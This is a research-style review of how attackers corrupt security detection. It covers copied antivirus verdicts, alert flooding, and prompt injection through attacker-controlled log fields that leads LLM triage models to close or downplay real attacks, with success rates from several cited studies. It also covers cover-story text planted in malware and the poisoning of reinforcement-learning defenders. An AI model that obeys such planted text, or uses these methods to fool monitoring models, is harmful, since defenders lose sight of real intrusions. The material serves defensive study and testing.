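*On the way to better testing* (Securelist, 2010), an article by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes two demonstrations. A German computer magazine created a clean file, asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file. Kaspersky Lab repeated the experiment with 20 clean files and added false detections for ten of them. Ten days later, other companies were flagging all ten, and as many as 14 companies were involved.

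The article acknowledges that some of these verdicts probably came from overcautious detection rules rather than copying. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a reply from a competitor, points out that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. But Dr.Web, another Russian company, reported a similar result. In *Like Kaspersky, Russian Antivirus Firm Dr.Web Tested Rivals* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015), its chief executive, Boris Sharov, says the company sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and half of all products did so within a week.

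Kaspersky Lab blamed magazines' antivirus tests for giving companies a reason to copy each other's verdicts without checking them. Some tests used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check individually, so testers labelled many of them using other products' verdicts. A product that correctly passed a clean file could therefore lose points if competitors had flagged the file as malicious.

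In 2012 and 2013, someone exploited the sharing system in a real attack. Eugene Kaspersky (2015) describes the effect on Kaspersky Lab, the company he co-founded, in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*. For several months, its laboratory received altered copies of popular programs, including the client for the gaming service Steam. Each contained malicious code where automatic analysis was likely to look. The laboratory correctly judged the copies malicious and stored them. When the publishers released updates in November 2012, the new files resembled the stored copies, so Kaspersky Lab's products flagged the updates.

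Other companies had the same problem. Dennis Batchelder, who directed antimalware research at Microsoft, told Reuters that one day in March 2013, many customers reported that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined their printer code. It took him about six hours to trace the cause to an altered copy of that code. His team later found thousands of good files that somebody had altered the same way. AVG, another antivirus company, usually received four waves of such files a year for about four years.

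In August 2015, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab of secretly sabotaging rivals for more than ten years. They said Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he thought were copying the company's work. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer incident. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and said it had been a victim itself.

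A second Reuters report, which the Moscow Times carried as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*, quoted a 2009 email in which Eugene Kaspersky used violent language about attacking AVG. Kaspersky Lab replied that the emails might not be genuine. Even a genuine email would show hostility but wouldn't prove sabotage, so the public evidence doesn't settle who was responsible. Several victims described the attack independently, however, which establishes that it worked.

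### Independent confirmation and allow-lists

The demonstrations and the real attack exploited different weaknesses. In the demonstrations, companies copied a verdict that was false from the start. Independent confirmation prevents this, because a company that analyses a clean file itself has a good chance of finding it clean. If two engines each wrongly flag 1% of clean files and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly flag the same file only 0.01% of the time. If the second engine copies the first, the figure stays at 1%, however many other engines also copy it. A security agent that counts verdicts should therefore count only those from separate analyses.

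The altered files of 2012 and 2013 would have passed this test because they did contain malicious code. The products then wrongly generalised from the altered copies to the originals. An allow-list of known-good files can correct this only for files already on it, and Kaspersky Lab's false alarms began when publishers released new versions. A company would need to add each update before its customers installed it, or allow anything that carries the publisher's valid digital signature.

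Allow-lists also protect popular software better than rare software. Sharov said that Dr.Web checks new detections against a collection of clean files but could never gather every clean file in the world. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) notes that false alarms on very widely used files are less common in its tests because vendors usually allow-list these files or fix the mistake quickly. A program that one company wrote for its own staff does not get this protection.

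By 2015, according to Reuters, security executives considered false positives much less of a problem, partly because companies had become less willing to trust a competitor's verdict. But an attacker can still design a file that fools many independent engines at once, as Yang, Wang and colleagues did with harmless programs.

### Fabricated threat reports

Companies also share intelligence as written reports that describe an attack and list the addresses, files and techniques involved. Language models make false reports easy to produce. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024), a literature review, cites 2021 work by Ranade, Piplai and colleagues that used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to generate fake threat intelligence.

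A convincing false report does damage when somebody acts on it, and a security agent can make that happen sooner. Suppose an agent reads new reports and adds every address listed as malicious to a watch list. A false report describes a plausible attack and lists the address of a server that the company's laptops get updates from. In a company with 343 devices, like the one Canale simulated, that one address could cause 343 false alarms a day if each device contacts the server once a day.

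A system that discounts frequent signals would soon stop showing these alarms, but the false report could then cause a false negative as well. Under Canale's weighting formula, 343 extra firings a day would reduce a watch-list rule's weight to about 3% of its score. If all the addresses on the list share that rule, a laptop's contact with a truly malicious server would no longer be enough by itself to raise an alert.

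Five articles about the same attack may all rely on one original report, so an agent should look for independent confirmation, such as a sample of the malware or matching traffic in its own logs. It could also check how many machines already use an address before adding it to the list. An address that every laptop has contacted for years is probably not new attack infrastructure, though it could be a legitimate update server that an attacker has taken over.

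### Filling the queue

An attacker can also cause false alarms without changing what a detector has learned, by doing harmless things that set it off. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), a design for agents that block network traffic, assumes that attackers can trigger alerts and influence the evidence through their behavior alone. Each false alarm may cause damage if an agent blocks automatically, and wastes people's time if they read the alerts.

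Suppose analysts can read 100 alerts a day. On an ordinary day there are 5 real alerts and 50 false ones, so they read everything. An attacker then plants 900 more. If the analysts read in random order, their chance of reading any given real alert is

100 / (5 + 50 + 900) ≈ 10%

The table also shows how likely they are to read at least one of the five real alerts, which matters if all five come from the same attack.

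| Planted alerts | Total alerts | Chance of reading a given real alert | Chance of reading at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 145 | 200 | 50% | 97% |
| 900 | 955 | 10% | 43% |
| 1,945 | 2,000 | 5% | 23% |

The first 45 planted alerts have no effect because the analysts had time to spare. With 900 planted alerts, the analysts still have a 43% chance of noticing an attack that leaves several traces, compared with 10% for one that raises a single alert.

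### What ranking changes

Few teams read alerts in random order. If they start with the highest score, a planted alert displaces a real one only if it scores higher. Suppose a real alert would normally rank 21st. If 1% of the 900 planted alerts outrank it, it drops to 30th and the analysts still read it, but if 10% do, it drops to 111th and they don't. An attacker therefore does better with 80 high-scoring alerts than with thousands of low-scoring ones.

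When Canale's simulated company grew tenfold, one pipeline's recall within the alert budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32. This pipeline sends severe alerts about running software straight to analysts and combines weaker behavioural signals by how rare they are. If analysts read alerts in random order, ten times as many alerts would cut the chance of reading each one to about a tenth, so ranking offset much of the extra noise. Computing power wasn't the limit, since each event needed about the same amount of processing as before.

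Canale multiplied normal activity and didn't simulate deliberate flooding. An attacker can choose activity that scores highly, so planted alerts could do more harm than the same number of alerts from ordinary growth. Such activity isn't hard to find. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed 16.9 million alerts for the security vendor Intezer. About 73,000 of them came from employees' use of AI tools, and the monthly number of these alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Only 0.02% were real attacks and 94.1% were noise, including ransomware alarms set off by the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude. At one customer, a single rule that fired on a developer's coding agent produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict.

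Intezer's system automatically closed 81.7% of the alerts related to AI tools and escalated only 5.4% to a person. Nobody planted these alerts, and closing most of them automatically keeps the queue short, but it may also help an intruder whose activity looks like a developer's coding agent.

Unfamiliar software is another source of high-scoring false alarms. MalConv, the neural network that Canale used to classify new programs, flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with development tools it had seen in training and 29.9% of those built with unfamiliar tools. When the simulated company's software was built with unfamiliar tools, classifiers of this kind, used alone, raised 57 to 539 false positives a day. An attacker who can install programs might therefore fill an alert queue with harmless files.

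### Triage and limits during a flood

A language model can help in a flood because it can read every alert. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false positives but also closed 21 of the 59 alerts in which it could see part of an attack. Applied to the flooded queue above, those rates would leave about 95 false alerts and 3 real ones, few enough for the analysts to read them all. A given real alert would have a 64% chance of reaching a person, up from 10%. But on an ordinary day the analysts have time for all 55 alerts, and the same model would lower the chance from 100% to 64%. It would make sense to let the model close alerts only when the queue exceeds what people can read. The model may remove less than 90% of the false alerts that an attacker designed to look serious.

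Limiting the number of alerts per source is simpler. If the 900 planted alerts come from three machines and each machine can contribute at most ten a day, only 30 reach the queue. The analysts then have at most 85 alerts in total and can read them all. An attacker who controls 90 machines could still plant all 900, but taking over that many would probably trigger other alerts. Limits work less well for traffic from the internet, where an attacker can often send from many addresses.

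If a system keeps only the first ten alerts from each machine per day, an intruder can trigger ten harmless ones in the morning and the system will discard the real alert that afternoon. The system should group the alerts from each machine and show the highest-scoring ones first, with a count of the rest. Canale groups alerts about one person or machine within 24 hours into a single case. With the best pipeline, analysts who opened the ten highest-ranked cases each day found 46% of the attacks. The test did not include an alert flood, but grouping should help in one because hundreds of alerts from one machine would take up only one place in the queue.

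Flooding can also overload the detection software before any alert reaches an analyst. When Canale sent events faster than the detectors could process them, a queue preserved every event but left detection hours behind. Dropping events at random kept the system up to date but missed attacks in proportion to the events dropped. Skipping one group of performance logs, which made up 14% of events and contributed almost nothing to detection, avoided that loss. A defender has to work out in advance which logs are safe to skip, and an attacker who learns which ones are skipped may try to act where only those logs would record it.

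## Attacker-written log text and missed attacks

An attacker can hide a real alert among a flood of harmless ones. They can also lead a language model to close the real alert by writing text into the logs the alert is based on.

### Evidence that the attacker writes

To inject a prompt through a document, an attacker has to place text in a web page or an email and hope that an agent retrieves it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that defenders record hostile requests on purpose, so an attacker can get text into a log without any extra work. One web request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. Defenders can't switch to a cleaner source, because a log that left out what attackers did would be useless.

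Attackers can get text into logs through ordinary fields, such as command lines or the user name in a failed login. For cloud services, *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) separates fields that the provider works out itself, such as which credential made a request, from those that the client supplies, such as the names of stored files. Providers copy the client's text exactly, which investigators need, but this also puts the attacker's words into the input of any model that reads the log. A decoy (a fake resource that only an intruder has reason to touch) makes the problem worse if the intruder can write to it, because the intruder can expect a defender to read whatever appears there.

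The attacker's text still has to reach the model. Canale's pipeline passes the model only the first 400 characters of each event's details, which cuts off long messages but leaves room for several sentences. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster from the DEF CON 34 security conference, Seymour catalogues which attacker-controlled fields survive collection in a company's production pipeline, then tests which agents they steer. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the attack passive because the text sits in stored logs until an analyst asks the model about them.

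### Commands, false authority and forged structure

Pandey and Bhujang sort the attacker's text into four classes. Direct commands tell the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless. Text with false authority is presented as a note from a senior analyst or administrator. Text with imitated structure copies the markers that separate log entries, so that part of it seems to come from the security system. Commands disguised as encoded data are meant to get past keyword filters.

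Imitated structure works because language models read markers loosely. Ordinary software decides where a field ends by exact rules, so a program can make an attacker's quotation mark harmless by putting a backslash in front of it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that models may still treat the altered mark as the end of the field. They describe the difference from a planted command by splitting the model's input into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. The attacker adds text *A* to the untrusted part:

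planted command: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

planted data: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model behaves as if its operator had written *A*. In the second, it keeps doing its job but treats *A* as something a reliable system recorded. A triage model might then read part of the user name in a failed login as a separate log entry in which an analyst clears the machine.

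Defences that separate instructions from data address only planted commands. When Choi, Kim and colleagues tested several of these defences on general-purpose agents, planted commands succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, but planted data succeeded in up to 50%.

### Forty-eight conditions on one model

Pandey and Bhujang tested every combination of their four attack classes, three tasks and four levels of defence. For each of the 48 combinations, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read 200 generated logs. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web request. The researchers added the attacker-written text to one attacker-controlled field in each malicious log. An attempt succeeded if the model labelled the attack benign, wrote a summary that left out or played down the attack, or advised against taking action.

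The table gives the success rates with no defence and then with the defence that had the lowest average.

| Attack class | Labels | Summaries | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
| Imitated structure | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Disguised as encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Direct commands never got an attack labelled benign under any defence, probably because developers train models to resist this wording. The disguised commands also failed under every defence, which shows that the model rarely missed these attacks on its own. The attacker's text must therefore have caused most of the missed attacks in the middle rows.

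The first defence put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The third kept the tags but limited the model to a few fixed answers. The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3%, 13.2% and 11.8% respectively. These averages understate the risk, because half of the attack classes hardly worked even without a defence. An attacker would choose false authority or imitated structure, and for those two classes the average fell from about half to just under a quarter.

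Combining defences sometimes gave less protection than using one alone. Tags alone cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels from 68% to 15%, but adding fixed answers raised it to 33%. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the false claim still reaches the model and that having fewer answers to choose from tips more decisions towards "benign". This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The difference between 15% and 33% is probably real, since each rate has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. It is a good reason to test defences in the combination a team will actually use.

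### Why summaries fail more often than labels

A model that labels a log only has to decide whether it shows an attack, and an obvious attack string is strong evidence that it does. To summarize the log, the model also has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to describe doubt. An attacker can influence all of these choices by inserting text that imitates the end of the log, followed by a verdict. In one example, the model described a log with a clear SQL injection as routine traffic.

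Imitated structure corrupted 96% of undefended summaries, but Pandey and Bhujang scored 0% as giving an explicit benign label. The corrupted summaries instead left out the attack, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitor that searched summaries for benign verdicts would have caught almost none of them. Scoring explains only a small part of the gap between the tasks. A summary can fail in more ways than a label, but the model also seldom softened its labels, for example from "malicious" to "suspicious".

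An analyst who reads a fluent summary also has little reason to open the original log. For *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson built a triage agent and changed one piece of evidence per trial. A single attacker-controlled field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, which made the mistake look like sound analysis. Wilson recommends watching first for alerts that the agent closes silently. Bad advice has more direct effects when an agent carries it out. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) found that some repair agents ran commands planted in cloud logs.

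GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. The logs came from templates, so they lacked the cut-off fields and parsing errors found in real logs, which might help or hinder an attacker. On the other hand, Pandey and Bhujang's attacker never saw the result of an attack or tried again.

### Layered defences and filters

Karanjai and colleagues ran a larger test on three models in production use and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026. Their benchmark has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and covers four attack aims: hiding activity, creating false positives, leaking information and taking over the model's output. With no special defences, attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. These rates are far above Pandey and Bhujang's overall average, but the two studies differ too much in attack aims and scoring for a direct comparison.

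They also split the text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time detected nothing suspicious, while the model, reading all the entries together, could reassemble it. This worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks reduced attack success by 90.4%, to 8.4%.

A failure rate of 8.4% may sound acceptable, but attackers can send more than one request. If ten attempts each had an 8.4% chance and were independent of one another, at least one would succeed with probability

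1 − (1 − 0.084)¹⁰ ≈ 58%

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a defence that stops a text once will usually stop it again. Failed attempts also leave evidence.

Filters based on fixed patterns miss most planted text when used alone. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, planted text in 20 alerts. Fixed patterns caught 3, while a language model that checked each alert for planted instructions caught 18. One of the two it missed took control of the triage model. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports a similar improvement on its own test set, from 25.0% to 94.5% of planted texts caught, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

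A filter raises far fewer false alarms if it checks only the alerts that reach triage instead of every event. A false-positive rate of 0.1% across the 422,509 daily events in Canale's simulated company would mean about 420 wrongly flagged events a day. Applied only to the 85 alerts that reach triage each day, the same rate would mean roughly one every twelve days. A filter at that point can therefore send everything it catches to an analyst. That is better than deleting the text and continuing, because harmless users have little reason to write commands to a triage model. Gazani and colleagues similarly raise a high-severity alert whenever their filter blocks a message.

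These filters mostly look for instructions, so they can miss text that only makes a false claim. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested current classifiers on pairs of professional emails that differed by one clause. One email in each pair claimed an authorisation the user had never given. The classifiers did not detect the manipulation, because nothing in the email showed whether the claim was true.

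### Cover stories

Attackers can put false claims in a malware file's names, version details and other text, which an analysis model reads as evidence. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *ALIBI*, added a non-executing section to malicious Windows programs that presents the program as part of a genuine security product and explains its suspicious behaviour as normal for such a product. Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of 50 programs malicious before the change and 30 of those 35 benign after it. Direct commands in the same place changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign.

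GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but the story substantially lowered the severity or confidence they reported even when their verdicts stayed the same. A lower severity can be enough for an attack to be missed if analysts never reach that alert in their queue.

Canale tested both kinds of text on triage. Even without interference, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite raised no alert for 44% of the detected attacks, and Gemini 4 raised none for 31%. Letting Gemini 4 investigate with tools reduced the number it missed from 12 to 9 of the 39 attacks, but increased false positives from 3.3 to 9.3 a day.

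Fixed instructions added very little to these losses. Canale ran each simulated world with and without the text and compared the verdicts. With the text in every field the attacker could write, flash-lite closed one attack because of it and kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of the text and became more likely to call the activity malicious.

The results changed when the attacker could adapt. Canale had a second model write a short text for the fields an attacker controls, read the verdict and try again. The percentages in the table exclude attacks that the triage model closed even without that text.

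| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Others closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Others closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Others closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |

Flash-lite closed 34 of 46 attacks and Gemini 4 closed 8 of 28, including those that needed no cover story. Every successful text offered an explanation: a program path that suggested an approved debugging session, a command line that looked like a health check, or a ticket number in a request for emergency access. Gemini 4, the stronger model, resisted better, and further attempts against it didn't help the attacker, although 24 attacks is a small sample.

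A real intruder wouldn't see the model's verdicts, but could guess them from whether a stolen account kept working, or could rehearse on another model. Canale replayed texts written for the two Gemini models against a small fine-tuned model. The small model closed 28% of the attacks without the texts and 36% to 40% with them, so rehearsing on a different model helped a little. The bigger obstacle for the attacker is that most attempts backfired. Gemini 4 called the activity malicious in 81% of them and flash-lite in 85%, so the first failed attempt might end the intrusion.

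### Why calling the text data doesn't help

Canale's prompt already told the models to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. A model can follow that rule and still be misled by a cover story in a field, because it has to use the data to make its decision, and the data can mislead it without containing a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation.

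The model can't ignore these fields either, because engineers do use emergency access during real emergencies, and the reason they type is often the best evidence of what happened. But the reason stops being good evidence once attackers know that the model relies on it.

Suppose half the emergency-access requests that reach triage are attacks. In past data, 80% of the legitimate requests included a ticket number, but only 10% of the attacks did. Among requests with a ticket number, the share of attacks was

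0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 11%

so a model that learned from this history would be fairly safe in closing them. If every attacker then starts to include a ticket number, the share becomes

1.00 / (1.00 + 0.80) ≈ 56%

The ticket number is now almost useless as evidence about the request, but the model still treats it as a sign that the request is legitimate. Nobody has broken into the model or given it an order. The number becomes useful again if a check in the ticket system confirms that the ticket exists, that it covers this machine and that someone other than the requester opened it.

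Prompting the model to be sceptical is a weaker defence. Choi, Jung and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to verify claims before accepting them. This roughly halved the benign verdicts, but the model still classified 42.9% of the malicious programs as benign. They conclude that an analysis system needs to separate verified facts from the attacker's claims.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest making the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict. A fixed rule could combine these citations with Manivannan and Alharthi's split between provider and client fields, and reject any benign verdict that rests only on text the attacker could have written. None of these papers tests that combination. The rule would have to run outside the model and get each field's origin from the collection system, because imitated structure can mislead a model about where text came from.

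### A policy that decides first

Canale uses the recommended policy's risk and confidence limits to restrict the effect of a wrong verdict. Some rare and severe signals also go straight to analysts. The policy never uses the model to judge alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more, so a cover story in one of those alerts does not harm the defender.

The complete pipeline's detection stage found 127 of the 209 attacks across three simulated worlds. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so only the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and all 25 attacks still produced an alert.

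The policy accounts for only part of this improvement. When Canale added only the risk and confidence limits to the simpler flash-lite setup, lost attacks fell from 17 to 11. Improving the detection that runs before the model had a larger effect. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks when it received alerts from simple signal weighting, and 67% when risk also spread between linked accounts and machines and the rules were tuned. There were 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

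Spreading the risk helps because one attack then raises alerts on several accounts and machines. In the complete pipeline, Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but at least one other alert stayed open for every attack. To avoid detection, an attacker would need a convincing story for every alert, including those based on logs the attacker can't write to. The adaptive attacker tried this on seven attacks, with four rounds of feedback, and failed each time. Twice it got the targeted alert closed, but another stayed open. Seven attacks are too few for a firm conclusion, since an attacker with a 35% chance of success on each one would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

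After finalizing the design, Canale generated three new worlds. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks, down from 61%, with the same 5.8 false positives a day. This time the model left four detected attacks without an alert. Two were of types that Canale had held back while tuning the rules. The perfect score on the first three worlds was therefore partly luck, though the losses were still far smaller than when the model judged every alert.

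The policy also can't help with attacks that never raise an alert. On the first three worlds, the pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types used for tuning, but only 14 of 81 attacks of the types held back from tuning.

The policy's weakest point may be the risk score, because an attacker can influence that too. Suppose two rules fire on a compromised server and each has a weight of 0.75. The combined risk is 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94, so the alert goes straight to an analyst. If the intruder has spent the previous days harmlessly triggering one of the rules until it fires 90 times a day, that rule's weight drops to 0.09. The combined risk is then 1 − 0.25 × 0.91, or about 0.77. This still produces an alert, but the model can now close it, so a cover story might work. Canale didn't test this combination. A defender could guard against it by using the undiscounted scores to decide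 which alerts the model may close, but analysts would then receive more of the noisy alerts that the discount was meant to keep from them.

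## Automated blocking, quarantine and repair based on corrupted data

Unlike closing an alert, an enforcement action changes an organisation's systems, so a wrong one can do damage even when there is no attack. It might cut off customers, delete a program that people need, or replace secure software with a vulnerable version. An attacker who corrupts the evidence behind these actions indirectly uses the agent's permissions, which are often much broader than the attacker's own.

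### When acting is worth the risk

Suppose an agent estimates a probability *p* that an attacker controls a certain service, and has to decide whether to block it. *W* is the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless service, and *M* is the cost of missing an attack. The average costs are:

blocking: (1 − p) · W

waiting: p · M

Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

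With W = 50 and M = 200, the threshold is 50/250, or 0.2. A harmless service might normally have a *p* of 0.05. The expected loss is then 47.5 from blocking and 10 from waiting, so the agent waits. If an attacker plants evidence that raises *p* to 0.3, the agent calculates an expected loss of 35 from blocking and 60 from waiting, so it blocks the service. The actual loss is 50, because the service is still harmless.

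When *p* is 0.3, the service is still more likely to be harmless than not, so the attacker doesn't need very convincing evidence. Raising *p* from 0.05 to the threshold takes evidence that the agent considers 4.75 times as likely during an attack as during normal use. The attacker could also raise *M*, the cost of a missed attack. If the planted evidence looks like ransomware, the agent might set *M* at 2,000. The threshold would then fall to 0.024, and the agent would block the service even at its normal *p* of 0.05.

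The formula assumes no loss from blocking a service that the attacker really controls. Usually, though, the organisation loses the service whether or not the attacker controls it. The loss from blocking is then always *W*, and the threshold becomes *W*/*M*, which is 0.25 in this example.

*W* grows with the number of systems or people a wrong action affects (its blast radius) and with the time needed to undo it. The table uses an assumed cost of 10 an hour for each affected machine and keeps *M* at 200.

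| Action | Machines affected | Hours until undone | W | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop, with automatic release | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Isolate a laptop until someone restores it | 1 | 5 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Block a server that 30 machines need | 30 | 5 | 1,500 | 0.88 |
| Block a server that 300 machines need | 300 | 5 | 15,000 | 0.99 |

Deleting the only copy of a database could do far more harm than any of these actions, and few verdicts are certain enough to justify it. At the other end of the table, automatic release limits the harm from each mistake but makes mistakes more common. The exact threshold in the first row is 0.048, so the agent would isolate a harmless laptop with a *p* of 0.05 even if nobody had tampered with the evidence. An attacker can also make a one-hour block permanent by triggering it again every hour.

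The rule only works if *p* is a real probability, and the scores that agents produce often aren't. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The risk from Canale's weighting formula scored 0.24, and the confidence that two Gemini models stated scored 0.25 and 0.18. Tuned rules that spread risk between linked accounts and machines scored 0.10. A team can correct its scores by checking how often past alerts with each score were real attacks, but the correction is no longer valid once an attacker chooses the evidence.

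### Evidence that points to someone else

An old way to make a defender harm its own users is to forge the source address of network traffic. The sender of a packet fills in this address, and some networks forward packets without checking it. An attacker can therefore send hostile traffic that seems to come from a business partner or from the company's own name server, which computers use to look up addresses. If the agent blocks the apparent source, the company loses its connection to that partner or server. The attacker doesn't need access to the company's or the partner's systems.

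Some protocols make it harder to get an innocent address blocked by forging it. A TCP connection, which most websites use, starts with an exchange of messages that an attacker with a forged address usually can't complete, because they never see the replies. An agent could therefore block only addresses that have completed the exchange. This doesn't protect harmless users who share an address with the attacker, and customers of a mobile operator often share addresses. Accounts have a similar weakness, because anyone who knows a user name can enter wrong passwords until an automatic rule locks the account. The log correctly records the failed attempts, but the account's owner didn't make them.

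*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a subtler attack in which intruders use legitimate tools and make targeted changes to telemetry. The resulting ambiguity can make automated defences overreact or mistake harmless behaviour for an attack. Planted samples can cause the same errors when a detector generates signatures from them, as when Autograph blocked legitimate requests.

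### Steering a defender trained by reinforcement learning

Some experimental defensive agents learn which action to take by trial and error, usually in a simulated network. At each step, the agent observes a state *s*, such as which machines seem compromised, takes an action *a*, then observes the new state *s′* and receives a reward *r*. Over many steps, it learns Q(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*.

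*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) considers two ways to poison a defence agent while it is still learning. The attacker can reverse the sign of some rewards, for instance 5% of them, so that the agent learns to prefer harmful actions. The attacker can instead falsify the readings for two machines, making a compromised one look clean and a clean one look compromised.

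*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (2019) describes how an attacker would choose the false readings δ:

choose δ to minimise Q(s′ + δ, a′)

Here a′ is the defender's best next action. Suppose a′ is to isolate a certain machine, which has a value of 8, and doing nothing has a value of 5. The attacker searches the readings it can falsify and finds one that, when falsified, lowers the value of isolation to 3. If the value of doing nothing stays at 5, the agent leaves the machine connected. In the paper, the attacker can falsify only a limited number of readings at once and has no access to the defender's model, so in practice it would have to estimate these values.

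Attackers usually need control of the sensors to falsify readings directly. In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) present a training environment in which attackers can instead create misleading readings through their activity on machines they have already taken over. The attacker works out which observation would make the defender take a particular action, then looks for activity likely to produce it. The defender can isolate machines, move services or divert suspicious machines to a decoy network, so a successful attacker could get it to take a healthy server offline.

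The misleading activity can be quite ordinary. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) tested a defender trained to stop data theft on a ten-machine network, against an attacker who followed known techniques and never tried to deceive it. The defender's performance dropped significantly when the attacker added only actions that resembled those of normal users.

In *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) formally analyse an attacker who has compromised part of an autonomous defender and uses it to steer the rest. Their aim is to identify the components that most need protection. This attacker starts with far more access than someone who forges a source address, but intruders often have that much access before anyone tries to contain them.

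### Automated defenders in a realistic network

Researchers have mostly tested these defenders in simulations. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) instead used a cyber range, a network built for security exercises, with 37 virtual machines. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files while an automated attacker spent two hours trying to take over machines. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

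Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every time step, the defender lost points equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each compromised machine, the availability rating of each machine that was shut down, and half the availability rating of each blocked machine. The table gives the average number of points lost with the simulated employees active. The direct attacker headed for the payroll server, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

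| Defender | Direct attacker: damage | Direct attacker: cost of defence | Direct attacker: total | Exploring attacker: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert by a fixed rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained on error-free alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Trained on alerts with 1% errors | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
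| Human operators | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the direct attacker, all the automated defenders reduced the damage, but their shutdowns and blocks caused greater losses than they prevented, so doing nothing was better. The best of them prevented 1,228 in damage but caused 4,157 in losses, so damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for it to be worthwhile. The human operators did well against both attackers because they ignored most false alerts, but there were only five of them, so their averages are rough.

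The false alerts came largely from the simulated employees. When Nyberg and colleagues removed the employees, the agent trained on error-free alerts spent 5,491 on defence against the direct attacker, less than half of what it spent with them present. Nobody in the simulation was trying to fool the agent, but an intruder who deliberately imitated busy employees could probably increase its spending in the same way.

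False alerts also helped the attacker. With employees present, the damage under the same agent rose from 816 to 1,435. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker had more time to act while the agent dealt with false alerts, since the agent could take only one action every 30 seconds. An agent trained with a small rate of errors waited 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the agent trained without errors.

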